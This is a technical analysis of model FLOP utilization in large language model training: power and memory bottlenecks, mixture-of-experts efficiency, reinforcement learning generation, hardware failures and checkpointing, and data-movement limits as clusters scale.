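A larger loss comes from the limit on electric power. The peak speed is calculated at the chip's maximum clock rate. The H100 has 132 processors, each doing 4,096 FLOP per cycle at 1.83 billion cycles a second, for a peak of 989 TFLOP/s. But multiplying large matrices without a pause takes more power than the chip may draw, so the chip lowers its clock rate. During one such test, Pedersen and colleagues measured an average of 1.35 billion cycles a second, so even a program that used every cycle would have reached only 74 percent of the peak.

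Newer chips have the same problem. Tao and colleagues report that very large matrix multiplications under the B300's power limit ran at between 1,163 and 1,366 TFLOP/s, or 52 to 61 percent of the 16-bit peak. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026) describes a similar effect on a chip from another company, Tenstorrent. With all 64 cores multiplying at full precision, the chip's clock fell to 57 percent of its nominal rate and its throughput fell to about half of the ideal.

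Programmers have some influence over this physical limit. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) explains that the clock rate of a chip at its power limit depends on how much energy the program uses. A program that moves less data inside the chip can therefore run faster, even if the chip never had to wait for that data. The energy also depends on the numbers being multiplied, so the 74 percent measured in one test is not a constant of the H100.

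The next loss comes from moving data to and from memory. A GB200 can read or write 8 trillion bytes a second, according to *LatentMoE* (2026). To reach its 16-bit peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s, it has to do about 310 operations for every byte it moves. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes 2*n*³ operations and moves at least 6*n*² bytes (three matrices with two bytes per number). That is at most *n*/3 operations per byte, so the multiplication can reach the peak only if *n* is above about 940. Adding two matrices takes one operation for every six bytes, which limits it to less than 0.1% of the peak.

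Matrix multiplications make up 99.8 percent of the arithmetic in a typical transformer layer, yet they take only about 70 percent of the time for Llama 3 405B. Much of the remaining time goes to operations with very little arithmetic, such as normalizing a layer's output. Software can reduce this time by fusing several operations into one, so that intermediate results stay on the chip. Reflection did this for Beam, but it also kept the values that pass from layer to layer in 32 bits instead of 16 for numerical accuracy, which increased memory traffic without adding to MFU.

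Mixture-of-experts models need more memory traffic for the same arithmetic, because each expert processes only some of the tokens. Processing *T* tokens with one expert takes about *T* operations for each byte of its parameters, so an expert needs more than 310 tokens at a time to keep a GB200 busy. If each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, the chips must gather about 10,000 tokens in total for each expert to receive 310.

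### Losses between chips

Chips that train one model together must exchange data at every step. They combine the parameter changes they have calculated, and in a mixture-of-experts model they also send tokens to the chips that hold the right experts and collect the results. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* estimates that in models like DeepSeek-V3, this exchange of tokens can take up to 60 percent of training time without optimization.

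The connections between chips have a physical speed limit that depends on distance. In Reflection's cluster, each chip could send 900 billion bytes a second to others in the same rack, but only 50 billion to chips in other racks. Reflection therefore kept the experts that exchange tokens within one rack. This is harder to arrange in larger clusters.

Chips can also calculate while data is on its way, but this can save much less time than the transfers take. Tao and colleagues split each batch in two so that one half could travel while the chips worked on the other. Exchanging tokens took 15 percent of the time in their test, so overlapping all of it with calculations would have made training up to 17 percent faster. They overlapped 72 percent of the exchange, but training became only 1 percent faster. The transfers and calculations used the same parts of the chip, so the transfers took almost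 twice as long and the matrix multiplications took 20 percent longer.

*CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from comparing many configurations. Those with more overlap could have slower steps, because the ways of dividing a model that allow more overlap can also create more traffic.

Better engineering could still recover much of the lost speed. Ding and colleagues found that one training framework, even with the best settings they could find, could be three times as slow as another on identical hardware. During Beam's pretraining, a normalization program occupied so much of each chip that the communication programs had to wait. Reflection replaced it with another, which cut the time per step by 10 percent.

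Pipeline idle time arises when a developer divides the layers of a model among groups of chips, so that each group passes its results on to the next. The last group has nothing to do until the first piece of the batch reaches it, and the first group has nothing to do while the last pieces finish. With *p* groups and *m* pieces of equal size, the idle share is:

**(p − 1) / (m + p − 1)**

With eight groups of chips and 32 pieces per batch, the chips sit idle 18 percent of the time. Using 128 pieces reduces this to 5 percent. But getting more pieces requires either smaller pieces, which make the matrices smaller and less efficient to process, or a bigger batch, which eventually stops helping the model learn. Engineers can also give each group several thin slices of the model instead of one thick slice, which shortens the idle time but requires more messages between groups.

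Each group of layers should also take equally long to run. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, which don't divide evenly among 16 groups, plus an additional layer for predicting several tokens ahead. In Nvidia's arrangement, the first group starts with three dense layers, which take less time to run, while two of the last groups have fewer ordinary layers to make room for the additional layer and for calculating the error.

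Uneven load among experts is partly a design choice. A small part of the network, the router, learns which experts are most useful for each token and sends the token to them. If one expert gets twice as many tokens as the others, the rest may have to wait for it. Random routing would spread the load almost evenly, but then the experts couldn't specialize. Tao and colleagues found that learned routing was about 1 percent slower than random routing in a small model with all its experts on every chip, and about 9 percent slower in a larger model with its experts spread over eight chips.

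Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance during training, but it doesn't always work. In one of Tao and colleagues' runs, the penalty fell while the imbalance grew.

### MFU in dense models

Google introduced MFU in 2022 with its language model PaLM, which reached 46.2 percent. In 2024, engineers at ByteDance and Peking University reported 55.2 percent on 12,288 chips with their training system, MegaScale. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on about 16,000 H100s that year. Patel and Nishball put the run's MFU at 41 percent for most of pretraining and 38 percent when the model was learning to handle texts of 131,072 tokens.

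All of these models were dense. Benchmarks published by Patel and Nishball suggest that Meta could have done better with later software. Llama 3 405B reached 54 percent MFU in 16-bit precision on up to 2,304 H100s. For GPT-3 on 128 H100s, software improvements alone raised MFU from 34 percent in January 2024 to 54 percent in December. But the benchmarks used Nvidia's own clusters and scripts, and a benchmark doesn't have to run for weeks. Llama 3 8B improved only slightly between November 2024 and April 2025, so the quick gains may have been over by then.

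### MFU in mixture-of-experts models

Recent results for mixture-of-experts models are lower. The table gives each speed as a share of the dense peak for the number format used. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports speeds but not MFU, so the percentages for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 are calculated from those speeds. For the GB300 and B300, the 16-bit peak is 2,250 TFLOP/s, the figure that Reflection and Tao et al. use, and the 8-bit peak is twice that.

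| Model | Chip | Format | TFLOP/s per chip | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, pretraining (steady) | GB300 | 16-bit | 473 | 21% |
| Olmo-core test models | B300 | 16-bit | 768 to 903 | 34% to 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB200 | 16-bit | 857 | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB200 | 8-bit | 1,048 | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB300 | 8-bit | 1,233 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H100 | 8-bit | 368 | 19% |
| Qwen3-235B | H100 | 16-bit | 320 | 32% |
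| Qwen3-235B | GB200 | 16-bit | 750 | 30% |
| Qwen3-235B | GB200 | 8-bit | 919 | 18% |

Only the Beam figure comes from the full training of a released model. The Megatron Core tests forced an equal load on all experts. The Olmo-core tests used random routing, and Tao and colleagues picked the highest speed they saw for each model. Learned routing reduced their speed by 9 percent, and adjusting for that would lower the 37 percent figure to 34 percent.

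DeepSeek reports that training DeepSeek-V3 took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens on a version of the H100 with slower connections. With 37 billion active parameters, that comes to about 340 TFLOP/s per chip, or 17 percent of the 8-bit peak. This is close to the benchmark's 19 percent, so forced balance doesn't seem to have greatly inflated the benchmark result.

The highest published speed for DeepSeek-V3 comes from a benchmark by Nvidia, the chip's vendor, which reports 1,648 TFLOP/s per chip on 256 GB300s. Nvidia doesn't state the number format, but its earlier result of 1,233 TFLOP/s on the same kind of chip used 8 bits. If the newer result did too, it is 37 percent of the chip's 8-bit peak, or 33 percent if that peak is 5,000 TFLOP/s, as for the GB200. Dividing by the 16-bit peak would give 73 percent, but that figure would be meaningless for 8-bit training.

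Nvidia also describes the record as roughly three times the speed of the previous generation, based on an early GB200 result of 606 TFLOP/s. The record is 1.6 times the 1,048 TFLOP/s in the Megatron Core tests. Most of that gain seems to come from software, since Nvidia says better software made the same GB300 system 1.5 times as fast in six months. JAX, Google's framework, improved almost tenfold over six months to 1,025 TFLOP/s, so it must have started at around 100 TFLOP/s, or 2 percent of the 8-bit peak.

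Most jobs are not optimized this carefully. Pedersen and colleagues collected the MFU of 608 training jobs that an Nvidia research group ran on H100s in late summer 2025, using between 8 and 5,888 chips. The average was 25.1 percent. The software miscounted the FLOP in 82 of the jobs, usually too high, but the counters on the chips gave almost the same average, 25.0 percent. An earlier review of several Nvidia clusters found an average of about 20 percent, below the 35 to 50 percent that the reviewers considered healthy. If Nvidia averages 20 to 25 percent on its own chips, other companies' everyday jobs are unlikely to do much better, although a developer has far more reason to optimize a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

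Beam's MFU fell from 21 percent in pretraining to 13.7 percent in midtraining on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, and to 7.7 percent at 512,000. Some of this drop may be because Reflection leaves the core of the attention mechanism out of its MFU. That core was only 2 percent of the arithmetic in pretraining, but its share grows with text length.

The Megatron Core tests give an idea of how much this can matter. Qwen3-235B needed five times as many FLOP per token with sequences of 131,072 tokens as with 4,096. Its MFU on GB300s with the longer sequences was 26 percent, but it would have been 5 percent if the engineers had used the FLOP per token for the shorter ones. Reflection prevents attention between separate documents, so the effect on Beam was probably smaller. Even so, the 7.7 percent figure doesn't prove that the chips were idle more than 90 percent of the time.

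### Why developers accept a lower MFU

A mixture-of-experts model can use the chips less well than a dense one and still be cheaper to train to the same quality. Tao and colleagues express the comparison as:

**GPU-hours (MoE) / GPU-hours (dense) = [FLOP needed (MoE) / FLOP needed (dense)] × [speed (dense) / speed (MoE)]**

In the benchmarks above, H100s training in 16 bits performed useful FLOP at 54 percent of their theoretical speed for a dense model and 32 percent for Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model. At those speeds, the mixture-of-experts model takes less chip time to train than the dense one if it needs less than about 60 percent as many FLOP to become equally good.

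In practice it often needs far fewer FLOP. Patel and Nishball estimate that pretraining Llama 3 405B on 15 trillion tokens would cost $29.1 million, compared with about $5 million for DeepSeek-V3. By the 6-FLOP rule, Llama needs about 11 times as many FLOP but costs only six times as much. DeepSeek therefore got about half as many FLOP per dollar and still paid far less for a model of broadly similar ability. The comparison is rough because the two cost figures assume different prices per GPU-hour.

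Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a formula for the error of mixture-of-experts models. They found that, for a fixed number of FLOP, the error kept falling as a larger share of the parameters stayed idle for each token, up to the limit of their data at 98.5 percent. They then fixed the hardware and training time instead, at four servers with Nvidia B200 chips for five days. Models with more than 96 percent of their parameters idle ran so inefficiently that the cluster couldn't complete the planned FLOP in time, even though this required only about 10 percent of its 16-bit peak, assuming eight chips per server.

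The best choice for the cluster was a less sparse model, which had a lower predicted error than the sparsest one, even though the sparsest one made better use of each FLOP. Sarkar and colleagues confirmed the ranking by training models with up to 250 billion parameters.

So below some level, a lower MFU does more harm than good, but that level is well below the highest MFU a developer could reach. Developers have been moving towards that level. In Tao and colleagues' list of published models, the share of parameters active for each token falls from 28 percent in Mixtral (2023) to 3 percent in the largest DeepSeek-V4 model (2026). Some of the efficiency that software engineers gain therefore goes into sparser models and doesn't raise MFU.

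### Utilization in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating the model's attempts, which uses a far smaller share of their theoretical speed than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model already has the whole text and can process thousands of tokens at once. When it generates an attempt, it has to finish each token before starting the next, and the chip has to read the active parameters from memory again for every token.

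Each 16-bit parameter occupies two bytes and is used in two operations per token, so generating a single attempt involves one operation per byte read from memory. A GB200 needs about 310 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, so it is limited to about 0.3 percent of its peak. Generating 100 attempts together lets the chip use each parameter 100 times for each time it reads it, which raises the limit to about a third of the peak for a dense model. In a mixture-of-experts model, those attempts are spread over many experts. Beam has 21 times as many parameters as it uses for one token, so its limit for 100 attempts would be about 1.5 percent.

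Generating thousands of attempts at once would help, but memory limits that too, because the chip has to store intermediate results for all the earlier tokens of every attempt and read them again for each new token. Reflection capped the number of simultaneous attempts to leave room for these results. It also kept an attempt's space reserved while the attempt waited for a tool, such as a program that tests the model's code.

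During Beam's main reinforcement learning run, Reflection used 3.9 to 5.4 chips to generate attempts for every chip that updated the model. The model learns from these attempts, so generating them counts as training compute. Judging them with a second model counts for the same reason. Generation takes 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, and the update takes another 6. Attempts that never reach an update, such as the 7 percent of one batch that Reflection lost when several racks failed, don't count.

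If every generated token goes into exactly one update, generation makes up a quarter of the FLOP but takes around 80 percent of the chips. Each generating chip then does one-twelfth to one-sixteenth as much useful arithmetic per second as an updating chip, and the average MFU across all the chips is 21 to 27 percent of the updating chips' MFU. If the updating chips ran at 13.7 percent MFU, as in Beam's first stage of midtraining, the average would be 3 to 4 percent. This calculation is an illustration, not a measurement. It leaves out attempts that are never used and the reading of text that tools return, which chips can do many tokens at a time.

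Developers can make generation more efficient with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. The chip then does more arithmetic each time it reads the parameters. Reflection built a small model with 1.93 billion parameters to do this for Beam. Faster memory also helps, but a higher peak speed hardly does. As long as generation remains this inefficient, a developer that moves chip time from pretraining to reinforcement learning will get fewer FLOP from the same chips, even if the MFU of each stage stays the same.

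### The MFU developers can expect to reach

Pretraining a mixture-of-experts model on current chips can reasonably be expected to achieve a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 30 to 45 percent, measured against the chip's peak speed for the number format used.

The lower end of the range allows for real runs being slower than tests. Tuned 16-bit tests reach 30 to 40 percent of theoretical speed, and the best 8-bit result is between 33 and 37 percent. Learned routing reduced speed by up to 9 percent in the Olmo-core tests, and DeepSeek's real run was about 7 percent slower than the benchmark of the same model. Either loss would reduce a test result of 34 percent to 31 or 32 percent. Beam and DeepSeek-V3 were below this range, at 21 and 17 percent, but both used chips that others have since run faster or software that has since improved.

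The upper end comes from the power limit. On the H100, the best benchmarks of dense models reached 54 percent of peak speed, nearly three-quarters of the roughly 74 percent that the chip could sustain. The B300 sustained 52 to 61 percent of its peak in large matrix multiplications, and the same fraction of that is 38 to 45 percent. A larger fraction of the sustainable speed will be hard to reach with a mixture-of-experts model, because it has to exchange more data and work with smaller matrices than a dense one.

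A developer that trained a dense model in 16 bits could aim for 55 percent, which MegaScale has already reached, but the developer would probably get a worse model for its money. The range could rise if future chips have more power per unit of peak speed, and fall if their higher peaks come mainly from 4-bit arithmetic. The range doesn't apply to generating attempts in reinforcement learning, where even a tenth of the peak would be a good result for a model as sparse as Beam.

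## Why utilization falls as clusters grow

Changing one factor in the formula for training compute can affect the others. A developer that can't train for longer needs more chips to increase compute, but utilization tends to fall as the cluster grows. If a developer uses ten times as many chips for the same length of time and overall utilization falls by a fifth, it gets only eight times the compute.

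Larger clusters are less efficient partly because faults are more frequent, and a single fault can stop every chip. Each chip also gets a smaller piece of the work, which means it has to exchange more data per operation.

### Failures become more frequent

Training is normally synchronous, which means that every chip must finish its share of a step before any chip can start the next. If a cluster averages one failure for every *m* hours that a single chip runs, then *N* chips together run without a failure for an average of:

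**M = m / N**

*FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts *m* at about 80,000 hours (nine years) for a typical GPU. For 16,384 GPUs, that means a failure every 4.9 hours. Real clusters stop more often because power supplies, network links, storage and software fail too. Meta had 419 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, or one every 3.1 hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026).

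*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 chips, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. It predicts a failure every 18 minutes on a cluster of 100,000 chips. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the incidents in two jobs on 9,600 chips, one training a dense model for three months and the other a mixture-of-experts model for one month. The table converts all these figures, and Beam's 103 recoveries, to a common scale.

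| Run | Chips | Time between interruptions | Chip-hours per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | 6,144 | 4.7 hours | 29,000 |
| ByteDance, dense model | 9,600 | 12.5 hours | 120,000 |
| ByteDance, mixture-of-experts model | 9,600 | 5.8 hours | 56,000 |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 51,000 |
| Meta's later job | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 83,000 |
| Meta's estimate for a larger cluster | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 30,000 |

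The companies count interruptions differently, and ByteDance's figures include restarts to change the code. Even so, the last column varies fourfold, so *m* depends on much more than the chip. ByteDance's mixture-of-experts job stopped about twice as often as its dense one on a cluster of the same size. Wan and colleagues explain that mixture-of-experts models need more custom software, which leads to more restarts and rollbacks to older code.

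Meta's interval of 18 minutes between failures is also shorter than simple scaling would predict. At the per-chip failure rate of its 32,000-chip job, a 100,000-chip job would fail about every 50 minutes. Meta's engineers had already fixed many of the most common faults in the smaller job, so a mature 100,000-chip cluster might run for longer than 18 minutes between failures.

### How often to save the model

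Developers limit the work lost to failures by saving checkpoints. Saving too often wastes time, but saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Young published a formula for the best interval in 1974, and *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) derives it more simply.

Suppose saving a checkpoint stops training for a time *C* and the developer saves one every *T*. Saving then takes a share *C*/*T* of the time. On average a failure strikes halfway between two checkpoints, whatever the distribution of failures, as *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) notes. The run therefore repeats *T*/2 of work for each failure, which is a share *T*/(2*M*) of the time. If each restart takes *R*, the total is:

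**share of time lost ≈ C/T + T/(2M) + R/M**

The loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to *T* is zero:

**−C/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, so T = √(2CM)**

At this interval, saving checkpoints and repeating work take equal amounts of time, a property that *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) uses to explain Young's formula. Putting the best interval back into the total gives:

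**smallest share lost ≈ √(2C/M) + R/M**

*M* is inversely proportional to the number of chips, so the first term grows with the square root of cluster size and the second grows linearly. The next table assumes one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, close to Llama 3's rate, with 30 seconds to save a checkpoint and ten minutes to restart.

| | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
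| Best interval between checkpoints | 17.3 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Time lost to saving | 2.9% | 9.1% |
| Time lost to repeated work | 2.9% | 9.1% |
| Time lost to restarts | 3.3% | 33.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 51.6% |

The approximation works only if saving and restarting are short compared with the time between failures, so it overstates the loss at 100,000 chips. A fuller calculation, in which failures are random and can also happen during a restart, gives a loss of 9 percent for the smaller cluster and 41 percent for the larger. Saxena and colleagues' formula, which accounts for restart time, lengthens the larger cluster's best interval between saves to 6.8 minutes but changes the total loss by less than one percentage point.

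Better checkpointing can remove most of the first two losses. ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, copies each chip's part of the model to another machine's memory when the network would otherwise be idle. Wan and colleagues report that it can save a checkpoint at every step while slowing training by less than 0.9 percent. Even with checkpoints this fast, the 100,000-chip cluster in the example would lose about 30 percent of its time, nearly all of it to restarts. If restarts took one minute instead of ten, the loss would be about 5 percent.

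A developer that doubles its cluster has to halve its restart time to keep the share of time lost to restarts constant. But restarts get slower as clusters grow. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections between chips took 17 seconds on 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds on 98,000.

### Goodput in large runs

So far, developers have kept these losses small on clusters of up to about 32,000 chips. Meta reported more than 90 percent effective training time for Llama 3, so each interruption wasted less than 19 minutes on average. Its later job on 32,000 chips reached 95 to 97 percent, or five to eight minutes lost per interruption. Zhao and colleagues had estimated a 19 percent loss for a cluster that fails every three hours and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. Their estimate implies restarts of about 24 minutes, much slower than Meta's.

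ByteDance's ByteRobust system reached a peak goodput of 97 percent on 9,600 chips by shortening every stage of a restart. It checks network hardware every 30 seconds, whereas a training job without these checks can take about ten minutes to report a dead connection. If the fault is hard to locate, ByteRobust removes the whole group of machines that contains it and leaves the diagnosis for later. Spare machines with the software already loaded take over. When engineers change the code, ByteRobust can restart the job on the same machines without setting them up again. In a test on 16,384 chips, this took 65 seconds, compared with 768 seconds for resubmitting the whole job. Goodput fell later in both runs, when engineers introduced software for long texts, and it was lower for the mixture-of-experts model.

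A batch of fixes raised Beam's goodput from 73.2 percent to 92.3 percent for the last 3.4 days. The fixes included better detection of faulty hardware, new alert thresholds and a different checkpoint frequency.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows that a typical restart disrupted training for about an hour. The chips did no training for a median of 9.7 minutes, then took another 50 minutes to reach 95 percent of their normal speed. At 9.7 minutes each, the 103 recoveries stopped training for 17 hours, or only 3 percent of the run. Most of the missing 23 percent must therefore have come from repeated work, a few long outages and the 1.7 days when Reflection used the cluster for other things. The slow warm-up counts against MFU instead of goodput. It lowered average MFU from 21 to 18 percent, which wasted more compute than the stops did.

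Such a warm-up would reduce utilization far more on a large cluster. Beam's run crashed again 19 times before it returned to full speed. A cluster that failed every 30 minutes would hardly ever reach full speed.

Goodput also leaves out the chips a developer holds in reserve. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack and gave the rest to less important work it could interrupt. ByteRobust needs far fewer spares, about four machines for a 1,024-machine job.

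Failures disrupt reinforcement learning less, because the chips that generate attempts don't have to run in sync. During Beam's main reinforcement learning run, only about 16 percent of failures hit the chips that updated the model and forced the whole job to restart. In the other cases, Reflection's software could replace the affected chips while the rest kept running.

### Training with part of the cluster missing

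Meta has tried to avoid full restarts on clusters of about 100,000 chips. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a ten-minute stop every 18 minutes would leave only 44 percent of the time for training, before counting repeated work. They therefore divided 98,304 H100s into 12 groups of 8,192, each with a complete copy of the model. The groups train on different data and combine their results after each step. When a chip fails, its group drops out and the other 11 continue. Once repaired, the group copies the current model from a healthy one and contributes zeros to the next combined update, which brings it back in sync with the others.

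Salpekar and colleagues calculate that this raises effective training time to 80 percent, assuming each failure stops the whole cluster for a total of three minutes. In their one full-scale test, the cluster stopped for about three minutes when a group failed and another 100 seconds when the group rejoined. With those times, the same calculation gives 72 percent. They later fixed two causes of delay, which should cut the total to about three minutes, but had not yet been able to repeat the test.

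The gain depends on how long the whole cluster has to stop. If *s* is that time, *R* the time to repair a group and *G* the number of chips in a group, the loss is about:

**s·N/m + (R − s)·G/m**

The first term still grows with the cluster, while the second stays the same however many groups there are. At Meta's failure rate, a cluster of a million chips would have a failure every 1.8 minutes, so stopping for three minutes after each one would leave no time for training. Each stop would have to last less than 11 seconds to keep the loss from stops below 10 percent.

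*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) keeps the model in memory that survives a crash of the training program, so a standby program can take over on the same chips. In its simulation of 131,072 chips, more than 95 percent of the time goes to productive training, even with such a crash every ten minutes. But this works only when the hardware is still usable. In 19 large ByteDance jobs, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures.

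*SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the same data to several groups, so that others can fill in when one fails. In simulations of up to 600,000 chips, this cut training time by 40 to 50 percent compared with ordinary duplication. However, the chips do two to three times as much arithmetic as the model needs. Repeated work doesn't count as training compute, so utilization falls to between a third and a half of what it would be without failures. The method is worthwhile only if restarts would waste even more.

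### Smaller pieces need more communication

Even if chips never failed, adding more of them to a run would eventually lower MFU. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) models this effect. It treats an AI model as a stack of matrix multiplications, which account for most of the arithmetic, and searches for the fastest way to divide them among a given number of chips.

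A developer can give chips different tokens, different parts of each matrix, different layers or different experts. Chips with different tokens have to combine their parameter changes once per step, while those that share a matrix have to exchange results after nearly every multiplication. Large runs combine several of these methods because dividing the work in only one way soon makes each chip's share too small.

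Suppose each chip multiplies two *d* × *d* matrices. The arithmetic grows with *d*³ but the data only with *d*². If a developer puts eight times as many chips on the same problem, *d* halves. Each chip then does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data, so it moves twice as much data per operation. At some point the chips spend more time moving data than calculating. Adding chips still speeds up training after that, but utilization falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of chips.

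Bigger training runs usually train bigger models, which gives each chip more to do. But the work in a single step doesn't grow as fast as the cluster. The most compute-efficient dense models use about 20 tokens per parameter, so parameters and tokens each grow with the square root of compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the batch, the set of tokens processed in one step, grows only with the sixth root. If the length of the run and the speed of each chip stay the same, a thousandfold increase in compute has these effects:

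| Quantity | Growth with compute | Change for 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Proportional | 1,000x |
| Parameters | Power of 1/2 | 32x |
| Tokens | Power of 1/2 | 32x |
| Batch size | Power of 1/6 | 3.2x |
| Number of steps | Power of 1/3 | 10x |
| Time available per step | Power of −1/3 | 0.1x |
| Arithmetic per chip in each step | Power of −1/3 | 0.1x |

Each chip does a tenth as much computation between updates, so fixed delays and data exchange take up a larger share of its time.

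### The critical batch size

A larger batch would give every chip more work per step. But the tokens in a batch serve to estimate which way to change the parameters, and once the estimate is good enough, more tokens hardly improve it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

**improvement per step = largest possible improvement / (1 + B/b)**

Here *b* is the batch size and *B* is the critical batch size, beyond which returns diminish quickly. When *b* is much smaller than *B*, doubling the batch nearly doubles the improvement per step, so the developer can take about half as many steps. When *b* equals *B*, a step achieves half of the largest possible improvement. A batch four times as large achieves 80 percent, which is only 1.6 times the progress for four times the compute. MFU would still look fine, even though the extra FLOP would improve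 the model only a little.

The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because the remaining errors are harder to detect and it takes more tokens to find the right direction for each update. A large run can therefore use larger batches than a small one, but estimates of how much larger differ widely. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph infer their sixth-root rule from theory. They also cite a DeepSeek study in which the best batch size grew roughly with the cube root of compute. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* cites a third estimate, in which batch size grows with the number of training tokens to the power 0.47. This is equivalent to compute to the power 0.24, about midway between the other two estimates.

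### The minimum time per step

The delay before a transfer or calculation begins puts an absolute limit on a run. More chips and cables can partly offset slow data transfer, but not this delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for a matrix multiplication on an A100, however small the matrices. They use 9 microseconds for each multiplication to allow for network delays as well.

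The layers of a model have to run in order. In Epoch AI's example, a model has 120 layers with two multiplications each, and each training step goes through all the layers forwards and then backwards. If each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, a step takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds. At most 1.8 billion such steps fit in three months. With 4 million tokens per step and 20 tokens per parameter, the largest possible model has nearly 400 trillion parameters, and training it takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP. Adding chips can't raise that total unless something else changes.

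Present runs are nowhere near this limit. Steps in Meta's 98,304-chip test took about 20 seconds, more than 4,000 times the minimum.

### The limit at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Data transfer lowers utilization long before these minimum delays stop a run from growing. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that, for dense models trained for three months on H100s, MFU drops below 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain once a run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. For mixture-of-experts models, the figure is 7 × 10²⁸. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025, it would reach 2 × 10²⁸ in late 2027.

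The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions, as these variations for dense models show:

| Change from the baseline | Start of the decline |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Fast short-range connections (NVLink) between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both hardware changes | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| Batch size grows with tokens to the power 0.47 | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
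| Batch size grows roughly with the cube root of compute | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

The batch-size rule moves the limit by up to five orders of magnitude, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the highest figure rather optimistic. A developer could also make its models wider instead of deeper, which would leave fewer operations that must run in sequence, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much this would harm the model.

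Longer runs also raise the limit. In the paper's simplified formula, it grows with the square of training time, because a longer run needs fewer chips at once and leaves more time for each step. Extending a run from three months to 8.6 months would raise the limit about eightfold, to 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A developer that stops at three months therefore loses training time and also reduces how much compute it can use efficiently.

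Other assumptions may make the estimate too high. Developers now often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which requires more steps for the same compute. In the simplified formula, the limit falls in proportion to this ratio, so a dense model trained on 1,000 tokens per parameter would reach it at a fiftieth of the compute if its batch size stayed the same. But the batch size would probably be larger. The speed and step time in Meta's test imply that a model with three trillion parameters would have processed about 49 million tokens per step, 12 times the 4 million that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used in the formula. Since the limit grows with the square of the batch size, a batch that large would more than offset the effect of the extra tokens. However, Meta's test was too short to show whether a model learns well from such large batches.

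Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also leave out failures, which they consider a challenge but "likely manageable". That may be optimistic. Failures were already a serious problem at the size of Meta's 98,304-chip cluster, which could do at most 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, about a sixtieth of the data-movement limit. Reaching that limit of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months would take 5.7 million H100s running at the speed of Meta's test. With one failure per 30,000 to 50,000 chip-hours, a cluster that large would have a failure every 20 to 30 seconds.

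### Newer chips

A faster chip can have a lower data-movement limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that the limit for dense models is lower on the H100 than on the older A100, because Nvidia increased the chip's arithmetic speed more than the speed of its connections.

Their calculation predates Nvidia's current racks. Fast connections linked eight chips in the H100 systems they studied, but link 72 in the GB300 racks that Reflection used for Beam. Each GB300 chip calculates 2.3 times as fast as an H100, but its connection to other racks is no faster than the H100's, at 50 billion bytes a second. Replacing the eight-chip server with a whole rack in the simplified formula, and assuming the GB200's memory speed, gives a limit of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Linking nine times as many chips raises the limit 81-fold, but using faster chips without faster connections between racks reduces it to about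 a fifth of that.

This is a rough calculation with the formula, not a new run of the full model, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that the formula could be off by an order of magnitude or two. Taken at face value, the calculation delays the decline from late 2027 to mid-2029 at fivefold growth. Money might run out first, since, as they note, even 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 H100 rental prices.

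### Training across several buildings

A cluster of 100,000 chips rarely fits into one building. Meta's test used four buildings, and the connections between them could carry only part of the traffic the chips could generate. Messages between buildings took about 30 times as long as messages within a rack. Salpekar and colleagues therefore kept each group of 8,192 chips within one building, so that only the exchange at the end of each step had to travel between buildings.

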